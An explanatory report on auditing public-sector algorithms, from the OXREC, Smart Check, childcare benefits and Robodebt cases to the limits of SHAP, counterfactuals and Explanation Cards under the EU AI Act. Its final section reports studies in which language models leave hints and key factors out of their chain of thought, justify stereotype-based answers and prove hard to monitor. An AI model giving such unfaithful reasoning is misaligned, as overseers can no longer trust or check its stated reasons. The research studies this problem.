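The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (February 2026) reported on OXREC, a tool that probation services use to estimate whether a suspect or offender will offend again within two years. OXREC uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex and drug use. Probation staff include the result in their advice to judges, and the inspectors found references to it in 97 published judgments. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) puts the number of cases at about 44,000 a year.

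OXREC is about as open as a model can be. Its developers at Oxford University published the formula with every weight, and each factor simply raises or lowers the risk. The inspectors compared that formula with the program code, the design document and the version history of the probation services' software. They found three faults, all present since the tool came into use in 2018:

- The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so it put prisoners' risk too low and everyone else's too high.
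- It counted people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, this group then got the right formula by accident.
- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 for general reoffending, instead of the published 0.571.

The services had also left out two characteristics in a way that distorted individual scores. The software treated everybody as free of severe mental illness, even people with psychosis. To avoid using migration background, it gave every person 30.75% of the weight for it, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had such a background. This can work for calculating a population average, but it gives the wrong answer for nearly every individual. The inspectors thought the services should have re-estimated all the weights, since each depends on the others.

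The inspectors ran the possible combinations of inputs through the model with and without the faults. For general reoffending, the faults changed the risk category for about 21% of combinations, putting 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. For violent reoffending, they changed the category for about 6%. These figures compare the software's results with those of the tool its developers intended, not with actual reoffending. If the simulation counted every combination equally, the share of real offenders put in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

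Without the formula, the inspection could not have shown that 0.512 was wrong. But the formula had been public for years, and the error survived because nobody compared the formula with the code. The published explanation was clear and complete, but it did not match the model that officials were using. A feature attribution computed from the software could have described the faulty calculation accurately without showing that it was wrong.

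Outcome testing might have caught the swap earlier. When the developers checked the tool on Dutch cases, it separated reoffenders from others less well than in Sweden, scoring 0.68 instead of 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The services could have repeated this check on the cases they collected after 2018, separately for prisoners and others, but they did not.

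Probation officers could not easily notice the errors because their screens did not show the weights, although the screens for three tools for sex offenders did show the points for each answer. Training material also told officers that their own judgement without OXREC was no more reliable than tossing a coin. An officer who could see how prison affected the score might have asked why the effect went in the wrong direction, but hardly anyone would have spotted the error in the weight for drugs, which had many decimal places.

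Openness about the tool's inputs helped more with identifying proxies. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck, who could see the inputs, argued that a person's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnic origin. The probation services replied that the score changed the result by only 0–2% on average. The Inspectorate saw this small effect as a reason not to use the score. Under the test of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an agency may use a likely proxy only if, among other things, it substantially improves the model, and an input with so little effect can hardly do that. Income was another likely proxy, and nobody had tested the tool without either input.

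The inspectors based their finding of a breach on the list of inputs and the missing justification, without measuring whether OXREC treated ethnic groups differently. In an answer to members of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the minister maintained that using neighbourhood and income could be justified under strict conditions, and said that the services were looking into possible discrimination.

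The inspectors went less far in assigning responsibility, blaming a lack of direction at the three probation organisations but naming no individual. They did not study how much OXREC had affected officers' advice or judges' sentences. To tell one prisoner whether the swap harmed him, someone would have to rerun his case with the right formula and find out how the judge had used the result. The director of the main probation service told Dutch television that she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences, but thought them very unlikely, DutchNews.nl reports. The service has stopped using the tools for now.

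The probation services also maintained that OXREC was not AI, because it does not keep learning. The Inspectorate disagreed, because a computer had derived the weights from data. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the case in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to examine the boundary between classical statistics and AI under the AI Act. This classification determines whether an agency must eventually write a technical file, but the formulas would have been swapped either way.

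### Britain's model for benefit advances

The DWP model that flags requests for benefit advances has had no comparable outside inspection. The National Audit Office, which audits the department's accounts, warned in 2023 that DWP had limited ability to test the model for unfair effects, partly because many claimants skip the optional questions about their background.

In a fairness analysis in February 2024, DWP's analysts found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in how often the model wrongly selected people. They did not test for race, sex, religion, sexual orientation or pregnancy. The public learned of this in December 2024, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained a redacted copy of the analysis through a freedom of information request. The redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse, and DWP argued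 that disclosure would help fraudsters. It kept using the model, saying that an employee makes the final decision.

The error rates showed a disparity but not whether a proxy caused it. A regulator would need the model's inputs and their weights to find out. Outsiders do not know the inputs, the weights or the size of the disparity, so they cannot judge whether the model meets any standard. The department's defence also relies on employees who, by its own account, do not know that a model referred the case. Not knowing this keeps them from deferring too much to the model, but also from correcting for a known bias.

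### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most agencies to build a welfare model that outsiders could examine. The city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents on request, and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). Lighthouse worked with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, and their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

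Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of their applications. It hoped to spare up to 125 residents a year from debt collection and to save €2.4 million.

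Amsterdam preferred an explainable algorithm to more opaque ones for Smart Check, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The algorithm, an "explainable boosting machine", calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so a person can see how, for instance, an applicant's assets affect the score. The 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

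This openness affected the design. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, discussed the plan with city staff from autumn 2021. The city then cut the number of variables and dropped age. The council still rejected the project in March 2022, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications are fraudulent. A better explanation would not have answered this objection, because the council objected to the profiling itself.

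#### Four measures of fairness

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
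| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: wrong flags as a share of sound applications | 25.86% | 43.88% |

By the false discovery rate, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. By the other measures, it was harder on everyone else. The city chose the false positive share, because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly. This measure is the product of the two above it:

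false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

For Dutch applicants, 34.58% × 39.60% gives 13.70%. Two groups can therefore have equal false positive shares even if the model flags one more often, as long as its flags for that group are more often right.

The figures also imply that, by the city's labels, about 47% of the Dutch applications in this data and 60% of the others deserved investigation. When such rates differ, an imperfect model cannot satisfy all the definitions at once, and Lighthouse found that narrowing one gap widened others. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation, and no measure in the table would reveal bias in them.

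The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Its inputs included neither nationality nor gender, so the list of inputs did not reveal these differences. The testers found them because they had data on both attributes and could compare errors between groups.

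They made the same comparison for the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite bias. The caseworkers more often wrongly selected women and Dutch nationals.

#### The correction and the pilot

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among applications that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. It also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, although the gap between parents and other applicants had grown.

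Before the live pilot, the city told the public in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected cases better than staff did. The city also promised that the algorithm would show which data had led to a flag. It said that one employee would check each flagged case, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

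The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in a pilot during spring and summer 2023. According to the journalists, the results supported neither claim about performance. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did and was hardly better at finding real problems. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

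A project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance, and neither is easy to check, because Lighthouse had only totals that the city had calculated and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

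It may be fair to call the results on bias "inconclusive". If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The project manager said that the city could not "definitely" show that the model was not discriminating, which is a weaker claim than saying that it was.

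Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the team had wanted perhaps another 12 months. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. By the time the pilot stopped, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. It went back to screening by caseworkers, whose biases it had measured.

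Lighthouse found the excess of flags fairly easy to explain. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people in the real population, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain. An interpretable model shows exactly how it calculates each score, but errors also depend on who applies and how investigators judge them, which the model doesn't include. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could still leave migrant women worse off. Testers would miss this unless they examined results for migrant women specifically.

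The city's willingness to share files may have helped outsiders examine its model more than its choice of algorithm did. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code of another welfare model. With these, the journalists could analyse that model too, and they found it biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Rotterdam told them it had never tested for such effects.

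### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Inquiries into past harm examine who was responsible as well as what went wrong. Over six years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The Pulitzer Center article describes families in debt and poverty, and reports that the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

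From April 2013, the authority's benefits department used a risk classification model to choose which applications staff should examine by hand. As in the welfare office example, the threshold depended on staffing, so when few officials were available, they received only the applications with the highest risk. The Algemene Rekenkamer notes that use of the model ended in July 2020 because the department had not adequately described the privacy risks and the measures against them.

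The Dutch data protection authority examined the tax authority's model and found that it used nationality as an indicator. It ruled this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. Knowing the model's inputs, a simple form of explanation, was enough for this finding. The regulator did not have to reconstruct every score or prove that a particular parent would otherwise have escaped a check.

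The model was only part of the affair. It selected people for scrutiny, and officials then reclaimed entire benefits over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' contribution. The authority also pursued whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency. Some of the evidence about officials' conduct came from their own messages, which even a fully transparent model would not have revealed. The consultancy PwC, which examined a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, found internal communications in which tax staff judged the risk of fraud by nationality and appearance.

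A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The committee blamed ministers and officials for ignoring warnings, parliament for passing a harsh law, and the administrative courts for upholding the harshest reading of that law for years. The cabinet resigned a month later, but prosecutors decided not to charge the tax authority or its staff. This is the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is hard to assign because many people contributed, and it persisted after investigators knew most of what had happened. The missing information was mostly about memos and warnings, which a local explanation of each parent's score would not have supplied.

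### Robodebt, a rule that anyone could explain

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not use machine learning, shows that an easily explained rule does little to guarantee correct decisions. From 2015 to 2019, the government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported while on benefits, the government claimed that they owed money.

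The law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and claim benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income while on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and so creates a debt she did not owe. A claimant who could not find payslips from years earlier had little chance of proving the government wrong.

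The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, concentrated on who had known that the scheme was unlawful, and when. It did not need experts to work out the calculation, and relied mainly on legal advice, emails, ministerial briefings and testimony. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet left out the need to change the law. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against the practice in decisions that were not public, and the government neither appealed nor changed the practice. In 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that cast serious doubt on the scheme, and officials left it as a draft.

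The government conceded a test case in November 2019. A federal judge later said it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. A separate investigation found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct.

Individuals could be held to account because the commission had a paper trail and could compel witnesses. Journalists and welfare groups had described the flaw by early 2017, so the scheme did not survive for lack of an explanation. For nearly three more years, no forum both heard the objection and had the power to publish its answer and stop the scheme. The government's letters to claimants were often unclear about how it had calculated the debt, so better explanations of individual debts might have led more people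 to object. But the tribunal had already accepted such objections, with no effect on anyone else's debt.

### A regulator tests explanations

In 2024 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, launched the AI Airlock, a trial scheme in which companies work with the regulator on problems that existing rules for medical devices do not handle well. One pilot project used a model that predicts risks for patients with chronic lung disease to study what clinicians need to know about a prediction to use it safely. Others dealt with false statements by language models and with monitoring products after their release.

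The Airlock provides different evidence from an audit. Companies apply to join, and taking part does not mean the regulator has approved their product. The Airlock can help the regulator decide what to ask for in an explanation, but the pilot did not test whether explanations expose faults that a company has missed or would prefer to hide.

### The evidence that settled each case

| Case | Main finding | Evidence that settled it | Role of an explanation |
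|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Dutch algorithms | Six failed | Contracts, access rights, missing bias checks | Input lists ruled out direct use of nationality in six |
| OXREC | Wrong formulas since 2018; likely proxies | Code and version history; simulations; list of inputs | Provided the standard for the code; revealed the proxies |
| DWP advances model | Unequal rates of wrong selection | Error rates by group | None in public |
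| Smart Check | No proven fairness or clear gain | Error rates by group in tests and pilot | Shaped the inputs; did not reveal the bias |
| Childcare benefits | Discriminatory indicator; unjust recovery | Model's inputs; internal messages; testimony | Settled the first finding, not the second |
| Robodebt | Unlawful debts, known risks | Legal advice, emails, testimony | Made the flaw plain but did not stop the scheme |
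| AI Airlock | No finding on compliance | Trials with volunteers | Was itself the subject of one trial |

Explaining the model was decisive for part of two cases, OXREC and the childcare benefits affair. In both, the investigators needed a fairly basic global explanation of which inputs the model used and, for OXREC, what their weights should have been. None of the findings in the table depended on a feature attribution. Records of what people knew and did mattered far more for establishing responsibility than any explanation of how a model calculated its result.

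This tally probably understates the value of explanation. Most of these systems were simple enough for an auditor to read, so they provide little evidence of how an overseer would manage with a complex model. When an explanation leads a designer to drop a bad input, as Amsterdam dropped age, auditors have no fault to find, so the tally omits that benefit. It also omits faults that investigators missed. A model with good error rates and a hidden proxy, like the one in the welfare example, could have passed its audit and would not appear in the table.

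## What mathematics and computer tests show about explanation methods

Auditors could read most of the systems described above directly, so they rarely needed a post-hoc explanation. When a model is too complex to read, a feature attribution or a counterfactual may be the only way a provider can explain an individual result. Mathematical results and computer tests suggest that such explanations help auditors decide what to investigate. The explanations alone cannot show that a model obeys a ban on using a characteristic.

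### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP compares a person with a reference person, or with many of them, and divides the difference between their scores among the inputs. Imagine changing the reference person's inputs to the real person's values one at a time and noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order of the changes, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For a model with d inputs, the share of input j is

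φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the person's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before j does. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from a game among its players.

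Suppose a model calculates risk as 10 × a × b, where a is 1 for a foreign passport and 0 for a domestic one, and b is 1 if the declared income differs from the tax record and 0 otherwise. An applicant with a foreign passport and an income mismatch scores 10, and everyone else scores 0.

| Reference person (a, b) | Order of changes | Effect of a | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | a, then b | 0 | 10 |
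| (0, 0) | b, then a | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Average | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | a, then b | 0 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | b, then a | 0 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | Average | 0 | 10 |

This model penalises a mismatch only in people with foreign passports. If a person with both is compared with a reference person who has a domestic passport and no mismatch, the passport and the mismatch each receive 5. If the reference person has a foreign passport and no mismatch, the passport receives 0 and the mismatch 10. Both calculations are correct, but a regulator who saw only the second would conclude that passports play no part. If the passport is a proxy for national origin, that choice of reference person would hide its effect.

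This can happen without anyone cheating, since an office might sincerely think it fairer to compare foreign applicants with each other. A mixed reference group gives a result in between. If a fifth of the reference people have foreign passports and none has a mismatch, the passport receives 4 and the mismatch 6. The effect also occurs in models that don't multiply the inputs. The earlier welfare model adds 0.10 for a foreign passport, and that input receives 0.10 when the applicant is compared with holders of domestic passports and zero when compared with other holders of foreign ones.

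### Who chooses the explanation

The provider or the agency normally chooses the reference group. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this is a serious problem whenever the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests. Developers looking for faults in their own model want the most revealing explanation. But someone contesting a refusal may use the explanation against the organisation that gave it, so the organisation has a reason to choose one that is hard to attack.

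The provider can choose which explanation method to use, and the choice can change the explanation. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction of one person's income. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to capital gains. The provider also controls the settings, such as how widely LIME varies the inputs, and can choose among counterfactuals. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

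The provider can even choose between models that perform about equally well. On data about diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. In a test on breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier that was 96% accurate were hard to tell apart from those of a classifier trained on random labels, so a plausible-looking attribution is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

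A regulator could remove some of this freedom by prescribing the method, settings and reference data, but prescribing the model would be much harder. Bordt and colleagues add that a complicated model has no uniquely correct attribution, so a regulator could not prove an explanation wrong just by producing a different one.

This description fits public agencies only partly. An audit office and a welfare office both want fewer false alarms, and the welfare office has little reason to hide anything while they work on that. Their interests diverge once a finding could lead to a fine or a lost court case. DWP redacted its own fairness analysis, which suggests that an agency may then be selective about what it explains.

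Dombrowski and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that a provider could also manipulate explanations deliberately, as did Slack and colleagues in 2020 in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. As Bordt and colleagues explain, many methods test a model on artificial cases that are unlike any real person, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of earlier claims. A provider can change the explanation by changing how the model treats these cases, without altering any real decision. Slack and colleagues extended the attack to counterfactuals in 2021. An auditor who reads the code might catch this kind of manipulation, but would find it harder to object to a provider that had picked the most convenient of several respectable methods.

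### How many cases an auditor needs

An association of claimants could collect its members' decisions and explanations and check whether they fit together. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many cases this would take. They treat an explanation for a person x as a region R around her and a simple rule g that should match the model f for everyone in the region. "Anyone with an income mismatch and a recent move is flagged" is an explanation of this form. The method known as Anchors produces such rules, and LIME implicitly does something similar. Two quantities describe each explanation:

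local loss = P( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R )

local mass = P( x′ is in R )

Here x′ is another person picked at random from the population. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the simple rule gives the wrong result, and the local mass is the share of the population in the region. The locality of a method, written λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation it gives. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, perhaps 10%, and tries to estimate how many people received an explanation whose local loss is at least that high.

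Theorem 4.1 is a lower bound. For any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong with a probability of at least one third, if the number of cases n satisfies

n ≤ c₀ / ( ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The auditor allows a margin of error ε₁ on the tolerance and ε₂ on the final estimate, and ε is the larger of the two. Theorem 4.2 is an upper bound: one procedure succeeds with a number of cases of the order of

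1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

apart from logarithmic factors. For small margins, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so an auditor needs about ten times as much data if the smallest region contains a tenth as many people.

Suppose a model has 20 independent inputs, and an explanation applies to a region that covers half the range of each input. If half of all applicants fall in the covered half of each range, the region contains (1/2)²⁰ of the population, or about one person in a million. In an office that receives 10,000 applications, the chance that any other applicant falls inside the region is about 1%. An auditor would need around ten million applications to find ten that do. Without other cases in the region, she can't tell a genuine explanation from an invented one.

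The theorem describes a worst case and assumes that λ is small and at least one input, such as income, varies continuously. Real inputs are also correlated, which can put more people in a region. An explanation that restricts only three of the 20 inputs would cover an eighth of the applicants in this example, or 1,250 people, and an auditor could check it easily. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can produce auditable explanations for tables of data with few inputs. They are much more pessimistic about methods that approximate a complex model with a straight line. In a geometric example, they prove that such an explanation either has a local loss of at least one sixth or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, which for 20 inputs is less than one person in a billion. Their analysis does not include SHAP because it is unclear what region a SHAP explanation covers.

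An auditor who can run the model doesn't have to wait for real applicants who fall inside the region. If she knows enough about the population to invent realistic cases, she can create 1,000 of them inside the region and estimate the local loss to within about three percentage points, however small the region is. With the code and the reference data, she can recompute an attribution and see how it changes with a different reference group. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only a third party with more access than the public can do this work, although they don't specify how much more. The AI Act gives access rights of this kind to national authorities but not to affected people.

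Such access also makes the provider's explanation largely redundant. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner who can query a model can test it directly for discrimination. An attribution could still help her decide which inputs to test, but she would do better to compute it herself, against several reference groups.

### What one explanation reveals about other cases

A ban on proxies applies to all of a model's decisions, so a regulator wants to infer from an explanation of one case how the model treats others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examined when this is possible. Their method starts with every model that the regulator considers possible. Once she knows the applicant's score, she can rule out the models that would have given a different one. Once she has the explanation, she can also rule out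 those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than before:

R(models with the same score and explanation) < R(models with the same score)

R stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit randomly assigned labels. The test is lenient, because any reduction in R counts. It still differs from a test of faithfulness, because an "explanation" that merely repeated the applicant's score would match the model perfectly but fail this test.

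SHAP fails this test when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The share of the score it assigns to each input depends only on the average score and on how the model treats cases that have at least one value in common with the applicant's. A deep enough tree can treat any sample of other people in almost any way without changing those quantities. With 20 inputs, SHAP combines more than a million different averages into 20 figures, which helps explain the failure. Counterfactuals fail in the same way if the model could be any smooth function.

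Explanations become informative when the model is simpler. SHAP passes the test for decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points, and counterfactuals pass if a small change in the inputs can cause only a limited change in the output. A provider can also add information to a single explanation, such as a guarantee that it would hardly change for similar people.

SHAP can fail even for a model that just adds up a separate contribution from each input. It reports each contribution correctly, but if the contribution can jump from one age to the next, a person who knows the amount for age 34 can't infer the amount for age 35. An agency with an additive model, such as Amsterdam's, can solve this by publishing the contribution for every age.

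These results depend on the regulator knowing little about the model. If the technical file limits the depth of the trees, she no longer has to consider every possible tree. The results also weaken the argument from compliance much more than the argument from responsibility, because a court may only need to know whether a wrong record decided this applicant's case. Rerunning the model with the record corrected settles that, even if it reveals nothing about anyone else. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods could be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act. That seems too strong for a correct counterfactual about a person's own record, but it is a fair criticism of a bare list of SHAP shares.

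### Explanation Cards

Several of the same researchers have since proposed a remedy. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) want providers to attach a card to each explanation, stating in plain language which conclusions the reader may and may not draw.

One of their examples is a loan decision by a decision tree fitted to German credit data. The applicant has no savings and the bank refuses her. The counterfactual is that she would get the loan if she opened a savings account and put 100 DM in it. She may not know from this alone whether 150 DM would also do, or whether the advice will still hold if she changes jobs while she is saving.

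According to the card, the advice holds for any savings above 100 DM, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the result. So she can expect the loan if she saves 150 DM and moves house, but she can't rely on getting it if she has a child in the meantime. The card also shows that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal for the same reason, and the same advice.

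A decision tree makes these limits easy to calculate. Each branch on the way to an approval sets a condition, such as savings above 100 DM, and together the conditions mark out the region in which the approval holds. For the statement about similar applicants, the researchers take the region defined by the conditions that lead to the refusal and keep the part where the suggested change would reverse the decision. They prove that when the model could be any continuous function, a counterfactual is informative with such a region but not without one. The region might still be too small to be useful, so the card has to show its size.

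The age limit would interest a regulator because the counterfactual mentions only savings, while the card shows that applicants older than 26.5 may get a different decision or different advice. A card could also have exposed the selective counterfactual described earlier, in which an office mentioned an applicant's earlier claims but not her foreign passport. The office would not have flagged the same applicant if she had held a domestic passport, so a truthful explanation covering "similar applicants" would have had to be limited to those with foreign passports.

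The provider still writes the card, though, and could make the passport hard to notice. The loan card's sentence about changes that might alter the decision ends in "etc.", which could cover any change. An advantage of the cards is that a single contrary case can refute a claim they make, for example an applicant who met every stated condition and was refused again. Such cases should be fairly easy to find if a few conditions define the region. For a more complex model, the region would probably be smaller or the list of conditions longer, and the auditor would again have too few cases.

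Günther and colleagues also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. In one of their tests on heart disease data, a patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers raised only the patient's age, although the SHAP values for age rose among similar patients. The card would warn the doctor of this by showing how far predictions can move. The researchers have not yet studied whether people understand the cards. The loan example is also an easy case, because an auditor could read a small decision tree without a card.

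### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) ranked explanation methods by how well each meets the Act's requirements. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A lawyer among them judged which properties each provision of the Act requires. Mandatory properties had a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. They then averaged the weighted ratings within each group, averaged the three group scores, and excluded methods of the wrong kind, such as purely local methods for the technical file.

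| Provision | Highest score | Next | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 86 | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Arts. 13–14 | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Art. 11 and Annex IV | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to turn a model into a set of if-then rules. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes as one input varies.

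SHAP's score of 0.80 for Article 86 is the average of 0.80 for robustness, 1.00 for faithfulness and 0.60 for brevity. Anchors comes next, although it received the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory under Article 86. Its short rules earn full marks for brevity, which offset the low stability rating when the scores are averaged. A court would be unlikely to excuse an unstable explanation because it was short.

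The ratings come from the researchers' reading of earlier studies, not from tests on models. ChatGPT produced the initial figures, and the researchers then changed all of them. They warn that the scores only compare the methods with one another and do not prove compliance. The ranking holds when the legal weights change by up to 0.2, but the researchers did not vary the ratings, which are more doubtful. SHAP has 5 out of 5 for never missing an input that matters, although in the example above it gave 0 importance to a passport without which the risk would have been 0. It has 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, despite the earlier attacks on it. With LIME's ratings on these two properties, 2 and 1, SHAP's score for Article 86 would fall from 0.80 to 0.63, moving it from first place to fifth.

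### Reasons written by language models

Many large language models now write out their reasoning step by step, in ordinary sentences, before answering. This "chain of thought" looks like the kind of reason an official might give, but it may not match what produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests of whether it does, which Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. They compared the answer with the one the model gave without any reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, rephrased it, and replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious error, the model was probably not relying on the reasoning.

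In another test, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. The same paper reports a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 models with downloadable weights, which found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. The two sets of figures come from different tests and models, so they do not show a trend. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models but still far from perfect.

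These failures also occur outside artificial tests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models answered yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gave reasons each time. It also found chains of thought that left out important parts of a model's decision without stating anything false. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports research in which models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

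Omissions from an explanation matter most when a rule bans the use of a characteristic. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, models often gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the feature behind the stereotype. If a model recommended investigating a benefit claim partly because of a foreign passport, its explanation might cite only the income figures, and every sentence in it could be true. Rather than rely on the explanation, a regulator would do better to change the passport in the file and see whether the recommendation changes.

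A regulator also cannot assume that a model that answers correctly has given its real reasons. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, but answers that depended on something other than the stated reasoning tended to be more uncertain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. An agency could therefore have an official check cases where the model is uncertain between answers. It should also keep the chain of thought with the final text, since *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the internal reasoning may be more faithful.

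Explanations may also differ in quality between groups. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 pairs of scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. The scenarios in each pair stated the same decision for the model to explain and differed only in a sign of the person's group, such as the name. All eight measures of difference were statistically significant, but this means little. Veldanda tested the absolute size of each difference, which cannot be negative, so almost any variation in wording will produce a significant result.

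The comparisons that record which group fared worse are more useful, and their results are mixed. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and contained 1.25 more distinct reasons. Those for Muslims contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those for Christians, though this result comes from only eight scenarios. Explanations did not differ significantly by race or age on any of the five measures in this comparison, and their tone did not differ significantly for any group. Four of the 25 results were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two.

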